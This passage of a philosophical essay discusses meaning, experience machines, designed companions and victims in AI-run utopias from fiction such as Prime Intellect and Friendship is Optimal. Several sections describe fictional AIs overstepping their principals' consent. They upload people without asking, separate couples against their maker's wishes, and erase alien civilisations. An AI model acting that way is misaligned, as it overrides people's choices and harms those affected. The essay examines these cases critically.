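At the end, though, he has a disturbing vision in which some people in Utopia decide that their lives aren't worth living if they are only games. They begin to persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that the scientific problems really need solving. Caroline reacts to Timothy's pit in much the same way.

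The philosopher Thomas Hurka has defended Suits by arguing that achieving something difficult is good in itself. On this view, chess is worthwhile because checkmating an opponent takes skill and planning, even though the final position of the pieces has no value. Hurka allows that a difficult achievement is better still when the result is also worth having. So a life of games would be good, but it would lack the added value of results like those a surgeon or a campaigner against slavery can achieve.

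Lawrence's Task shows the difference. According to Williams, five of the eight people who reached Lawrence by the intended route were death jockeys who wanted to see if they could do it. They congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left. For Caroline, the same planet is a barrier between her and the man she holds responsible for four hundred dead worlds. She makes the journey harder by refusing to repair the ship. Her boat is an unnecessary obstacle by Suits's definition, but she has an urgent reason to reach him, and she rows for six months without wondering whether the trip is worth it.

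The usual objection is that an obstacle seems arbitrary once a person knows they chose it and can remove it. Caroline goes to her party in handcuffs, as a joke, and could make them vanish with a thought. A climber who could ask a godlike machine to put her at the summit is in a similar position. When she is cold and frightened halfway up, she may wonder why she shouldn't ask, and her earlier decision not to is a weak reason.

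People already live with weak answers of this sort. Nobody has to learn the violin or run a marathon, and a helicopter can take a climber most of the way up many mountains. People also strengthen the answer by involving others. A violinist who stops practising lets down her quartet, so she has a reason to continue that she can't remove by changing her mind.

Williams himself found purpose in a project that he didn't describe as necessary to anyone's survival. When explaining why he hadn't finished his sequel, he said that having no purpose is one of the biggest problems for the novel's characters, and that he had since acquired one. He had been teaching himself engineering and filling his garage with test samples of papercrete, a building material made from paper and cement.

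Some readers suspect that chosen struggle leads back to wireheading. Miessler (2015), in *Summary*, reads the novel as teaching that happiness comes from struggling and succeeding, so we would lose it if we removed the drives that make us struggle. We might therefore build safe experiences in which people struggle and succeed, but he asks why we wouldn't then send the happiness straight to the brain. Suits's definition gives an answer. An electrode could satisfy a golfer who wanted only the feeling of having sunk the ball, but not one who wants to sink it with a club.

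### Worthwhile things

Caroline's first step, that a meaningful life needs something at stake, is not obvious either. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf says that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". On this view, people have to love what they are doing, it has to be worth loving, and they have to be able to do something about it, but they don't have to be in danger.

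Wolf requires both halves because neither is enough alone. A bored doctor may do a lot of good without finding any meaning in it. Someone who spends a lifetime copying out *War and Peace* by hand may be entirely absorbed, but most of us would doubt that the life was meaningful. Wolf borrows another case from Richard Taylor, who imagined the gods taking pity on Sisyphus and giving him a drug that makes him love rolling his stone uphill for ever. She grants that he is now happy, but he is still rolling a stone to no purpose.

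On this view, life in Cyberspace can have plenty of meaning. The Catholic community Timothy left is full of people who love each other, raise children and worship together. Anyone can make music or master a difficult subject. The wireheads' lives have little meaning on both this view and Caroline's, but here the reason is that they have turned away from everything worth loving, not that they are safe.

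Prime Intellect does leave people much less chance to protect worthwhile things, though they can still create, admire and share them. A nurse, a firefighter or a conservationist might love their work because somebody needs it, and in Cyberspace nobody does. They could find other things to love, but they would have lost the kind of meaning they knew best.

It is hard to know how much to regret no longer being needed. A doctor who wished for more disease so that her work would still matter would misunderstand its purpose. If protecting people gives life meaning because those people matter, she should be glad when they no longer need her, even if she has to find something else to do.

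Cyberspace isn't entirely free of need, because someone has to plead for the alien worlds in storage. When Caroline learns about them, she stops playing death games and sets out across an ocean. By Wolf's standard, she has found something worthwhile and devoted herself to it, even though she says nothing matters in Cyberspace. But she finds it because of a terrible wrong at the root of that world. Her example doesn't show what would be left for her to do in a Cyberspace without that wrong.

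### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that humanity has solved all its practical problems through mature technology and sensible government, and asks what people would have left to do.

Bostrom separates two ways of being unnecessary. One is shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, and it needn't be a disaster. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* notes his point that retired people and children don't have jobs, and we don't usually regard this as a failure. They fill their days with other things.

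Deep redundancy affects those other things too. People with free time might exercise, but a drug could keep them equally fit. They might go shopping, though a machine that knew their taste would choose better. They could study, but technology might put the knowledge directly into their brains. Even parents might find a machine more patient and skilful with their children than they were. In each case people could carry on, but the result would no longer depend on their effort, so they would lose an ordinary reason for doing so.

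Prime Intellect's subjects live with a high degree of deep redundancy, because the machine can do nearly everything for them. It stays out of their minds, though, so it can't install knowledge.

Bostrom then looks separately at several values that people tend to lump together when they worry that such a life would be empty:

| Value | What it is, roughly | How it fares in a solved world |
|---|---|---|
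| Interestingness | How varied and absorbing a life really is, as opposed to whether the person feels bored | Technology can cure the feeling; over very long lives, variety itself may run low |
| Fulfilment | Using and developing what is in one's nature | Largely survives, since people can do this without anyone needing the result |
| Purpose | Having a goal that gives one good reason to make an effort | The value most at risk, though people can create new goals or inherit them |
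| Meaning | A purpose that takes in most of a life and rests on something beyond one's everyday concerns | May survive for people who have such a purpose, such as a religious calling |

Caroline's complaint mixes the last two. She lacks a purpose because Prime Intellect will do anything she might aim to do, and she describes this lack as if it made life worthless in every way.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes the layers of Bostrom's defence of utopia as answers to increasingly strict views of what counts as cheating. The first layer is pleasure. If all else failed, technology could give people bliss, along with the feeling of profound meaning that some people get from drugs or mystical visions. This settles how life would feel, so people who still object must care about whether the feeling is justified.

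For them, Bostrom adds better experiences. Utopians could appreciate great art and scientific truth with minds far more refined than ours. They could also enjoy small pleasures without tiring of them. His example is the 162,330th cup of tea, apparently a joke about Peer's 162,329 table legs.

People who want activity and the risk of failure can have sport and games, as Suits suggested. People who want to make a difference could give each other purposes. In one odd version, one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Mount Everest, so the climber really does spare someone unhappiness. Alexander reasonably finds this gimmicky. A more natural example is a footballer whose whole country cares about the World Cup.

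Someone might refuse purposes that other people have made up for their benefit. Bostrom's best answer is that machines can't do certain things for us. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her wish that they remember her. Such purposes depend on who acts, so more capable machines wouldn't remove them.

This seems to be the strongest part of the case, and it also counts against step 3 of Caroline's argument. Prime Intellect can produce almost any result, but it can't keep a promise or mourn a friend on someone's behalf. It's unclear whether such acts are enough to fill eternity. Alexander adds that a strict critic could still demand a unique contribution that changes many living people's lives, and Bostrom may have nothing to offer that critic, but most people don't make such a contribution now.

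CelestAI has more options than Bostrom's climber. If a resident of Equestria values being needed, CelestAI can create a pony who needs them. The pony's need would be real, since the pony thinks and feels. But CelestAI would have created the pony to give the resident a purpose, which may bother the resident for the same reason the Everest scheme bothers Alexander.

### What the reviewers found missing

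Alexander's main complaint is that Bostrom's book contains several pieces of fiction but no story set in the utopia it describes. After reading the book, Alexander isn't sure he could write one in which outsiders would recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. He can imagine sport, communities and rituals, but not how they would fit together in a world without limits.

The challenge is fair but perhaps not decisive, because a good life can do without much of the trouble that a story needs. Twenty years of a happy marriage may make a dull novel. Williams may have chosen his characters partly for this reason, since a death jockey is easier to write about than a contented Catholic village.

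Astral Codex Ten also doubts that sport would survive. Suppose scientists understood genes and training perfectly. A computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect programme, and the gold medal would go to whoever hadn't missed a session because of something like a funeral. If athletes had artificial bodies, the one with the best body would win. Team games would be harder to predict, but the same problem would affect each player.

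This is a good argument about elite competition, but it applies less well to amateurs. Most amateur runners already know that they won't win a race and can guess their time to within a few minutes, but they still run.

Religion might suffer from too much knowledge as well. If vastly intelligent people worked out which faith was true and how each act of worship counted, going to church might become a routine matter of meeting known requirements. People who could edit away their sinful impulses would also have little to confess. Some believers would reply that they have always hoped for certainty.

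Alexander's favorite suggestion is one Bostrom barely develops, of zones where utopia doesn't apply and anyone who falls into a crevasse dies. But Alexander asks what should happen if a fallen climber shouts from the bottom that they have changed their mind. An agreed word could bring rescue, but some people might want a zone without one.

Williams had already explored part of this with the Death Contract, in which Prime Intellect enforces the commitment but removes the consequence. In Alexander's harshest zone, the commitment and the consequence would both be binding, which the First Law forbids. A machine that could offer such a place to adults who understood the risk might have satisfied Caroline without involving anybody else.

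People might also visit a hard life without knowing it was a visit. Alexander imagines spending a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of the world outside. The visitor would have Napoleon's fears and ambitions, and would wake up safe at the end. This solves the problem Caroline had with Timothy's pit, since the visitor wouldn't know about the party to come. But the visitor would believe something false about what is at stake, and a person who objects to cheating might like that even less. Williams similarly thinks that immortals who keep growing would sometimes have to "un-grow", perhaps through gradual forgetting or a periodic reset, and that they would probably find it unpleasant.

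Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, questions whether people need purpose. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it, and he thinks Bostrom's brief mention of this is a better argument than the ones Bostrom develops at length. The argument would undercut Caroline's first step, because if a person can live well by paying attention to what is in front of them without wanting anything more, losing every goal might be more a liberation than a disaster.

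McCluskey also thinks Bostrom is too concerned with satisfying the values of people like himself, academics in rich Western societies. These values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. McCluskey expects his feelings about purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years. Caroline's feelings about purpose hardly changed, but she has lived only six hundred years and deliberately avoided adapting.

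McCluskey also criticizes Bostrom for raising the possibility that population will grow until people are poor again, but saying too little about how to prevent it. The book gives intellectual reasons for hope, but McCluskey finds that it falls short emotionally. Caroline could make the same complaint if she were told that her nature is fulfilled and that she will never run out of tea.

### Whether the ending proves Caroline right

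In the last chapter, Caroline gets what she asked for. She and Lawrence have to find food and make everything they use, and either of them could die. If her argument is right, their lives should now have meaning.

Lawrence and Caroline seem to find meaning after giving up their powers. Lawrence begins in despair, sobbing that he has killed everyone. Within about a week he is content in a way he had never thought possible, and he falls in love for what seems to be the first time. Caroline gives up her death stunts because she wants this life to last as long as it can. In his essay, Williams says that another day becomes worth working for because they can't be sure of having it. Miessler also reads the ending as two people finding meaning by giving up their powers.

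Caroline also had no gentler way out. Prime Intellect would not let her die, or leave as a dissatisfied citizen of an ordinary country can, and she expected everyone else to end up wireheading anyway.

However, two people made the decision for the fourteen trillion who lived in Cyberspace. Williams says that most people did not share Caroline's dislike of the machine and that a great many worshipped it. For centuries she had resented the machine for making her young without asking, which she remembered as a violation, yet she did something far more drastic to everyone else without asking them. Even if life in Cyberspace lacked meaning for her, she wasn't entitled to end it for others, such as Timothy's parents, who had not complained.

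Caroline decides for her descendants as well. Lawrence would like to teach them more, but she withholds metalworking and even the use of a bow to shoot arrows, because she hopes to delay the day when someone shoots his brother. She knows that some of them will die because they have to get close to the animals they hunt. Her youngest son has a painful condition that she can't treat. Nugget spends her life trying to work out what words such as "Trigonomee Tree" mean, and has to promise to burn her notes to get part of the answer. These people have far more at stake than Caroline once had, and like her they didn't choose it.

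The chapter also gives reason to doubt that mortality is what Caroline was missing. Once she and Lawrence are comfortable, she says they could settle where they are and live long, boring lives, but she decides to walk to Arkansas because it will be a challenge. They could be killed on the way. So even with death restored, she wants an unnecessary obstacle. She also says she is happy because, for now, she has no choices to make.

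As she lies dying in a hot spring, she thinks that if she could rise from the water as a young girl again, she would, because her people are few and they need her. She resented this rejuvenation in Cyberspace, but would now accept it gladly because there are people who would be worse off without her. The first step of her argument would be more convincing if it were that a meaningful life requires someone to need what one does. Being needed has no necessary connection with dying, and a world could provide it without putting everybody in danger.

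If Prime Intellect made the empty Earth, as in Williams's unwritten ninth chapter, then the machine gave Caroline a life in which she was needed. Williams planned to include Caroline and Lawrence's children as characters in his sequel. In that version, real people needed her for seventy-three years, inside the world where she had said this was impossible. She could still object that the machine had deceived her about where she was, and that she would never have agreed to it.

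## Companions and surroundings made to measure

If Prime Intellect made the empty Earth, Caroline spent seventy-three years in surroundings a machine had designed for her. CelestAI designs the surroundings for all her residents, and she also designs many of their friends and lovers. Life in such surroundings can include effort, purpose and company, but many readers still feel that something about it is fake.

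### Whether a shard is an experience machine

Philosophers usually approach this feeling through Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate a woman's brain so that she felt she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She would pick her experiences in advance from a large library and come out every two years to pick more. Inside, she would not know about the tank. Everyone else could plug in too, so she couldn't refuse on the grounds that other people needed her.

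His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If only experiences mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse the machine, since it offers better ones than ordinary life does.
2. Most of us would refuse, even after setting aside practical worries.
3. So something besides experience matters to us.

Nozick suggested three things that life in an experience machine would lack. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had floated in a tank for years would be neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind, clever nor stupid. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can build, and some of us want contact with something deeper.

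A shard supplies much of what Nozick found missing from life in his tanks. When Light Sparks studies magic, he works out the answers himself, and he wouldn't learn them if he gave up. Butterscotch thinks and feels, so when he comforts her, she really feels better, and how he treats her shows what sort of person he is. Whether CelestAI wrongs Butterscotch by creating her for him is a separate question. Light Sparks also knows where he is and agreed to upload, though he doesn't know what CelestAI does to the rest of the universe to keep Equestria running. Some residents share a shard with people they knew on Earth, whereas everyone in Nozick's tanks is alone, even if the whole human race has plugged in.

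The shard does worst at giving residents contact with something deeper. CelestAI invented the landscape and the laws of magic, so a resident who discovers a new law is learning what CelestAI decided. Mathematics is an exception, because even CelestAI can't change which numbers are prime.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that ordinary virtual worlds are not experience machines, because people who enter them make real choices, nobody has scripted the results, and they meet others who are doing the same. He thinks a person could live a good life in such a world. This is a fairly good defence of a shared shard. It is weaker for a private one, because CelestAI can predict what a resident will do far better than he can, and without scripting his choices she can build his surroundings so that he makes the ones she wants.

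Nozick also imagined two other machines. A transformation machine would turn people into any sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect on the world that they might have produced themselves. He still thought something would be missing, and he was most disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives for us. CelestAI acts as a transformation machine when she alters Lars. Cyberspace isn't an experience machine, but Prime Intellect is very nearly a result machine, so Nozick could object to Cyberspace for much the same reason Caroline does.

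### What people choose when researchers ask them

The second step of Nozick's argument is that people would stay out of the machine. Most philosophers say they would stay out, but they might be unusual, or might just be reluctant to give up the life they have.

Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that their brain had been connected to an experience machine by mistake, and that a computer program had produced the life they remembered. They could stay connected or return to reality. De Brigard varied what the stranger told them about their real life.

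In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers began by giving students an offer much like Nozick's. Many of those who refused gave reasons that Nozick had told people to ignore, such as the risk of a breakdown. So Weijers wrote a version about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Most of his best experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to say which life he should choose from now on, based only on what was best for him. Neither choice was the status quo, and the participants had nothing of their own to lose.

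Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with less drastic offers in *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018). Some participants could take a pill that would give them pleasant experiences without a tank, and others a pill that would make them function better in ordinary life.

| Study | What participants considered | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | They are in a machine, and in reality they are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
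| De Brigard | They are in a machine, and learn nothing about their real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | They are in a machine, and in reality they are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | An offer like Nozick's | 16% |
| Weijers | A stranger who has spent half his life in a machine | About 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | An experience machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
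| Hindriks and Douven | A pill that improves functioning | 89% |

Half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine even when leaving meant a life in Monaco. Nearly all of them should have left if people cared only about having good experiences, or only about being in contact with reality, whatever it was like. De Brigard concluded that people strongly prefer the life they are used to.

That preference need not be a mistake. A student who stays may love her sister and not want to lose her, even after learning that her sister is part of a program. The millionaire's life may also seem like somebody else's. About one student in eight chose prison over a pleasant illusion, which suggests that a few people care a great deal about reality.

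Hindriks and Douven's results have a different explanation, because the machine and the pleasant pill both replace the status quo. People seem to dislike the tank itself, or the scale of the disruption. The popularity of the other pill suggests they will accept quite a lot of artificial help if they can still live in the ordinary world.

These experiments weaken two common arguments about Equestria, because readers who say they would never upload and residents who say they would never leave may both be showing attachment to the lives they already have. But the roughly even split over Weijers's stranger gives little support to either side on whether reality matters, as Weijers says. The studies also recorded what people say about an imaginary choice, which may differ from what they would do and from what would be good for them. None of the studies offered a world whose inhabitants have feelings,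 so they don't show how many people would accept a shard.

### Lovers without feelings

Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) is about partners who exist only to please one person. It begins with a remark from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky partly agrees and treats the lair as a minimum standard. He says anyone whose plan for the future would be less fun should build the lair instead.

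Yudkowsky objects to catgirls, by which he means romantic partners of any sex or shape who behave like people but have no feelings. A friend once told him that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls. When Yudkowsky said he would get bored, the friend proposed to modify his own brain so that he wouldn't. Two years later the friend had changed his mind.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that love may be the most complicated thing people do for fun. It combines kindness to friends, negotiation with allies and outwitting enemies, and it involves another brain as complicated as one's own. Lovers want things for each other and also wince at each other's pain. If people transferred the pleasure of love to something without a mind, they would lose their most complex kind of fun, and human life would become simpler.

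Yudkowsky admits that there is a problem to solve, because evolution gave men and women partly conflicting interests, and most people are not what most members of the other sex would ideally choose. He can easily imagine men retreating to their perfect catgirls and women to their perfect catboys, until the sexes live at opposite ends of the galaxy and have nothing more to do with each other. He would rather give both sexes a few small psychological nudges. People would still have to love somebody who wasn't made for them, but he guesses that the nudges could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration for large parts of the population.

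Yudkowsky's readers questioned whether an artificial partner has to be simple. One compared a well-designed catgirl to a chess computer, which has no feelings but might give the world's best player more interesting games than any human could. Yudkowsky replied that a person who sympathises with something that feels nothing must either deceive himself or change what he cares about. Someone who does neither, he argued, will miss out on the sympathy people can have with each other now, and on any closer union of minds that later technology might allow.

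Another reader pointed out that the owner of a volcano lair can leave whenever he gets bored and meet other people. The same reader wondered whether somebody at the beginning of agriculture had similarly worried that grain stores made food too easy to get. Easier access to food did change what it meant to be human, but hardly anyone wants to go back. A further comment extended Yudkowsky's worry beyond sex. People also differ over politics, religion and food, so machines could give everyone company that agrees with them on every subject, and each person would end up in their own echo chamber.

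The argument about sympathy doesn't apply to Equestria, where the ponies have feelings and may be as complicated as any human lover. Yudkowsky says that creating partners with feelings raises a separate class of objections. His worry about people drifting apart still applies, because a pony designed to suit Light Sparks is likely to be easier company than another human.

At the end of *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky says he would like humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he can see, but concedes he can't show that this wish should bind people who don't share it.

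### The failed utopia on Mars

The next day, Yudkowsky published a short story, *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), in which the perfect partners do have feelings. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell, young again, beside the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who tells him she is five minutes old. A withered figure appears and explains that a man it calls a wise fool raised an artificial intelligence, asked it to make people happy, and gave it 107 precautions, including never lying and never tampering with human minds. In about three hours, the AI grew powerful enough to remake the world.

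The machine has worked out that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible. It isn't allowed to alter their minds to make them more compatible, so it has separated them. All the men are now on Mars, each with a woman created to suit him, and all the women are somewhere far away with partners of their own. Nobody will grow old. Stephen objects that he is happily married. The machine assures him that his wife, Helen, will have a long and happy life but will not stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her.

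The machine knows that its maker would not have wanted this, but he didn't program it to care. One of his precautions requires it to die if 90 per cent of humanity asks it to. The figure is 89.8 per cent when Stephen makes his request, and a moment later the machine is gone, leaving everyone where they are.

Yudkowsky's nudges would deal with the mismatch between the sexes by making humans more attractive to one another, while CelestAI's changes make humans attracted to ponies.

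Commenters were sharply divided, and many liked the place. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read. Another asked what was supposed to be bad about it, since men and women could meet again in a few decades. A third thought the struggle to reunite humanity would give people a worthy purpose. Several said an end to ageing would make up for a lot.

Others replied that the reunion would never happen, because people with perfect partners would stop wanting it. One reader found this the most frightening part of the story, because someone determined to stay loyal might be unable to remain unhappy for twenty years in a place built to cheer him up. He ended his comment by promising twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's research institute. Years later, apparently the same reader replied to his younger self. He now thought that the world on Mars, though far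 from ideal, was a huge improvement on the real one, and that he had made a show of horror because he disliked rigid ideas about men and women.

Some readers objected to what the machine had overlooked. One woman imagined herself on Venus with an ideal man and saw no reason she would stop missing her father. Readers also complained that the story had no place for gay people and treated women as if men wanted them only for romance. One said that even a five-year-old would ask about his friends who were girls.

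A reader in a same-sex relationship, unmoved by the story, proposed a version without artificial partners. In it, the machine calculates that everyone would be happier with a different human being, so it breaks up every couple and moves the former partners too far apart to find each other. This variation is useful because it leaves only the forced exchange, so anyone who is still horrified must object to something other than designed companions.

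Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether as many women would defend a story about Helen and her new partner. He suspected that his readers were being contrary and would have criticised a world he considered good. But he acknowledged that he might rank Stephen's world low only because he had better ones in mind. At least one reader's comment supported this, saying that they would probably accept Stephen's world if the only alternative was the status quo.

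De Brigard's results suggest another reason for the split. Readers consider Mars as an offer, and most of them lose nobody when they imagine accepting it, whereas Stephen loses Helen. Within minutes of the change, almost nine-tenths of the people in the story want the machine dead, and many of them presumably lost someone too.

### Living beside a superior mind

A machine might need to provide companions even for people who were content with the ones they had. In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), the essayist John David Pressman distinguishes several outcomes that people treat as one when they say they fear AI. The mildest is what he calls existential ennui, in which machines learn to satisfy every human desire, including the desire for company, at least as well as other people can. Even if the machine is wise and generous, people have to live with being worse than it at everything, and they may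 have to do so alone, because their friends would rather spend time with the machine too.

Pressman thinks CelestAI's custom social circles solve this problem. He says people barely tolerate human geniuses, and most are content because the geniuses are somewhere else. CelestAI could keep every resident company herself, but they would resent watching her outdo them all day. So she gives them ponies to live among and lets them forget how much cleverer she is.

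CelestAI's method also lets more people succeed. In Cyberspace, only one death jockey can hold the top rank. If a million people who want to be the best magician live in one world, 999,999 of them will be disappointed. But CelestAI can put each of them in a separate shard and make each one the best magician there.

Yudkowsky considered a cruder version of this in the discussion of *Interpersonal Entanglement*. People could live among human-shaped things that had lower status and no feelings, and so believe they belonged to an elite. He doubted it would work, because people may not compare themselves with things they know aren't people. CelestAI's ponies avoid this problem because they think and feel, and can really lose. But a resident who learned that she had filled the town with magicians slightly worse than herself might feel like a child who finds out his father has been letting him win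 at chess.

Pressman adds that everyone a resident meets is CelestAI in disguise, which makes the arrangement sound much lonelier. He also calls the ponies full people who matter as much as the humans they befriend, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Light Sparks has company if Butterscotch has a mind of her own, one that CelestAI built and keeps running. If she is only CelestAI in disguise, he is talking to the superior mind he was supposed to forget, and he is almost as alone as the woman in Nozick's tank. The story presents the ponies as thinking for themselves, so they are probably full people.

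### What happens to the humans they knew

Even if the ponies are good company, residents may lose something when ponies replace people. *Love in the Time of Algorithms* discusses Ovid's tale of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue, Galatea, comes to life. Once she is a real person, she might leave him or decide she doesn't want to be married to her creator. The essay argues that real love begins at that point, because Pygmalion can now lose her. AI companions stay devoted whatever happens, so the essay describes them as perfect partners for people who find human complexity inconvenient.

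Butterscotch is a harder case than a devoted chatbot. She has desires of her own, but CelestAI chose them so that she would suit Light Sparks. A defender could point out that evolution and upbringing also settle much of whom we are able to love before we meet anyone, though neither shaped anyone specifically to love Light Sparks. Butterscotch's love can make him happy, but unlike a stranger's love, it isn't evidence that someone with no special reason to favour him did so anyway.

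Nozick gives a different reason for keeping the people one already has. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he says that people who love each other are not looking to "trade up" to a partner with better qualities, because they have formed a shared identity that exchanging partners would destroy. The machine in *Failed Utopia #4-2* trades up on Stephen's behalf, so hearing how well the new woman suits him doesn't help him.

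CelestAI could respect this kind of love. If two uploaded friends value each other, and not just wit or kindness that a pony could supply more of, separating them would leave a value unsatisfied, and her rule is to let them share a shard. The danger is that they drift apart. Suppose a resident arrives with twenty human friends and each year loses touch with 3 per cent of those who remain. After fifty years he has about four left, and after a century about one. On Earth he would have made new human friends, but in Equestria most of his new friends are ponies. He has lost nearly all the friends he arrived with, though CelestAI never acted against anything he valued at the time.

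It is hard to say who has lost by this. The resident has plenty of friends, and he might reasonably think that a friend's species doesn't matter. But someone who wants human company has nobody to visit if everyone else stays at home with their ponies. CelestAI could notice that several residents felt this way and bring them together. A company that sells artificial companions has less reason to do so, since it makes money when its customers stay at home.

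### Artificial companions today

Chatbots that act as friends or lovers already exist, and researchers have begun to measure their effects on people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people, but they chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reports trials in which about 3,500 people used systems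 that sought a relationship more or less strongly. After a month, there were signs of attachment but no discernible benefit to psychological health. These studies are very weak evidence about perfect companions, because the chatbots can't inspect a user's mind as CelestAI can, probably feel nothing, and have had weeks rather than centuries to make somebody happy.

In 2023, Roman Leventov, a LessWrong contributor, questioned whether AI partners were good for their users and proposed restrictions, including a ban for most people under thirty. Iceman replied, "Compared to what alternative?" (*All of iceman's Comments + Replies*). He thought life was already horrific for the many men who had no partner. Leventov answered that single people need not suffer if the rest of their life is all right, and that many of those who do suffer are probably clinically depressed. He accused the industry of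 selling relief from symptoms because it brings in steady money, without addressing causes such as social isolation.

Iceman and Leventov have each chosen the comparison that suits his case. Iceman compares an AI partner with the loneliness a man has now, and Leventov compares it with a society that has dealt with the causes of loneliness. Iceman's comparison is the relevant one for a lonely man deciding what to do this evening, because the man can't bring about Leventov's society by himself, but Leventov's is at least as relevant for a government deciding what to allow.

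## Those who pay for the inhabitants' happiness

Iceman and Leventov were arguing about what artificial companions do to the people who use them. Many readers who call Equestria or Cyberspace a horror accept that most residents are happy, but object to what the machines do to aliens, people who refuse to upload, minds created for another person's benefit, and whatever can now never exist.

### The alien worlds

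Caroline rejects Lawrence's distinction between inactive worlds and erased ones. "Then they're dead," she says. One of her reasons for risking a crash is that the machine might restart the aliens, who might do a better job than humans did. Williams never shows whether the machine restarts them. CelestAI's victims have no hope of being restarted, because she takes their planets apart for material.

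Prime Intellect keeps the aliens switched off because they might one day threaten humanity, which Lawrence calls "a very small risk of a very great harm". It isn't doing so to save space, since in the novel's physics the universe can hold about 10^81 bits, or roughly 7 × 10^67 for each of the fourteen trillion people in Cyberspace.

That reasoning works only if the aliens count for nothing, in which case any chance that they would destroy humanity is enough to justify switching them off. Suppose instead that there were as many aliens as humans, and the machine gave an alien life a thousandth of the weight of a human one. Switching the aliens off would then make sense only if they had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity. According to Lawrence, they greatly outnumbered humans at the time of the Change, so the chance would have to be higher still.

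It is hard to justify giving aliens' interests no weight at all. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, 2015) starts from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The paper applies this principle to machines, but it covers aliens equally well. An alien who suffers and makes plans differs from us in ancestry and body, and neither difference seems relevant. Perhaps people may favour their own species, as parents favour their own children, but that would not permit killing aliens in case they become dangerous, any more than parents may kill their neighbours' children for that reason.

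Williams has written about the victims again. FictionDB's *Upgrade* describes a short story of his, set in the same universe, in which an ancient species on a distant world is having an ordinary day.

Lawrence's definition of "human" leaves out animals too. Caroline notices that many people forget to include animals in the worlds they design, so much of Cyberspace seems to have none. Williams believes that most animals are conscious.

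Caroline later decides for herself who counts as human. In her village on the empty Earth, when a baby has no hope of survival, the family leaves it outside for animals to take. She teaches her descendants that these babies were never human and that it would be wrong to grieve for them as they grieve for others. She has no medicine that could save them, but deciding that they don't count makes their deaths easier to accept, much as Lawrence's definition did with the aliens.

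### People who refuse

An editor at TV Tropes describes CelestAI's service as "completely consensual". CelestAI does follow her rule against forced uploads, but the rule doesn't protect the lives that people who refuse want to keep.

A town's hospital might have twenty doctors and need at least ten to stay open. Most of us would grant each doctor the right to upload. But when the eleventh leaves, the hospital closes, and patients who never agreed to anything lose their care. They can hardly blame any one doctor, but they can blame CelestAI, who could run the hospital with a tiny part of her resources but doesn't, because a working hospital would make it easier to refuse her.

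In *Friendship is Optimal: Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan writer, Defoloce, civilisation has nearly collapsed. CelestAI enlists a former American soldier named Greg to reach people who are now willing to upload. Some of them presumably refused when life on Earth was better.

Nobody could refuse to enter Cyberspace, because Prime Intellect moved everybody there without asking. TV Tropes calls Cyberspace a "Lotus-Eater Machine", its term for a pleasant illusion that traps people. Before the Change, according to the same page, Prime Intellect was designing planets for anybody who didn't want to share their land. It could therefore have offered objectors a planet made of real atoms, at least for a while. But they could have died there, and the First Law requires Prime Intellect to prevent that.

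A refuser might reasonably prefer Prime Intellect's method to CelestAI's. Prime Intellect respects people's choices less, but it doesn't leave anyone to starve in an empty city.

### Whether uploaded people survive

The number of CelestAI's victims depends mainly on whether people survive uploading. The readers who said that someone with the same memories is the same person were taking the psychological view of personal identity, which usually also requires the right sort of causal connection between the earlier mind and the later one. Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism. If he is right, David dies when CelestAI takes his brain apart, and Light Sparks is somebody else with David's memories.

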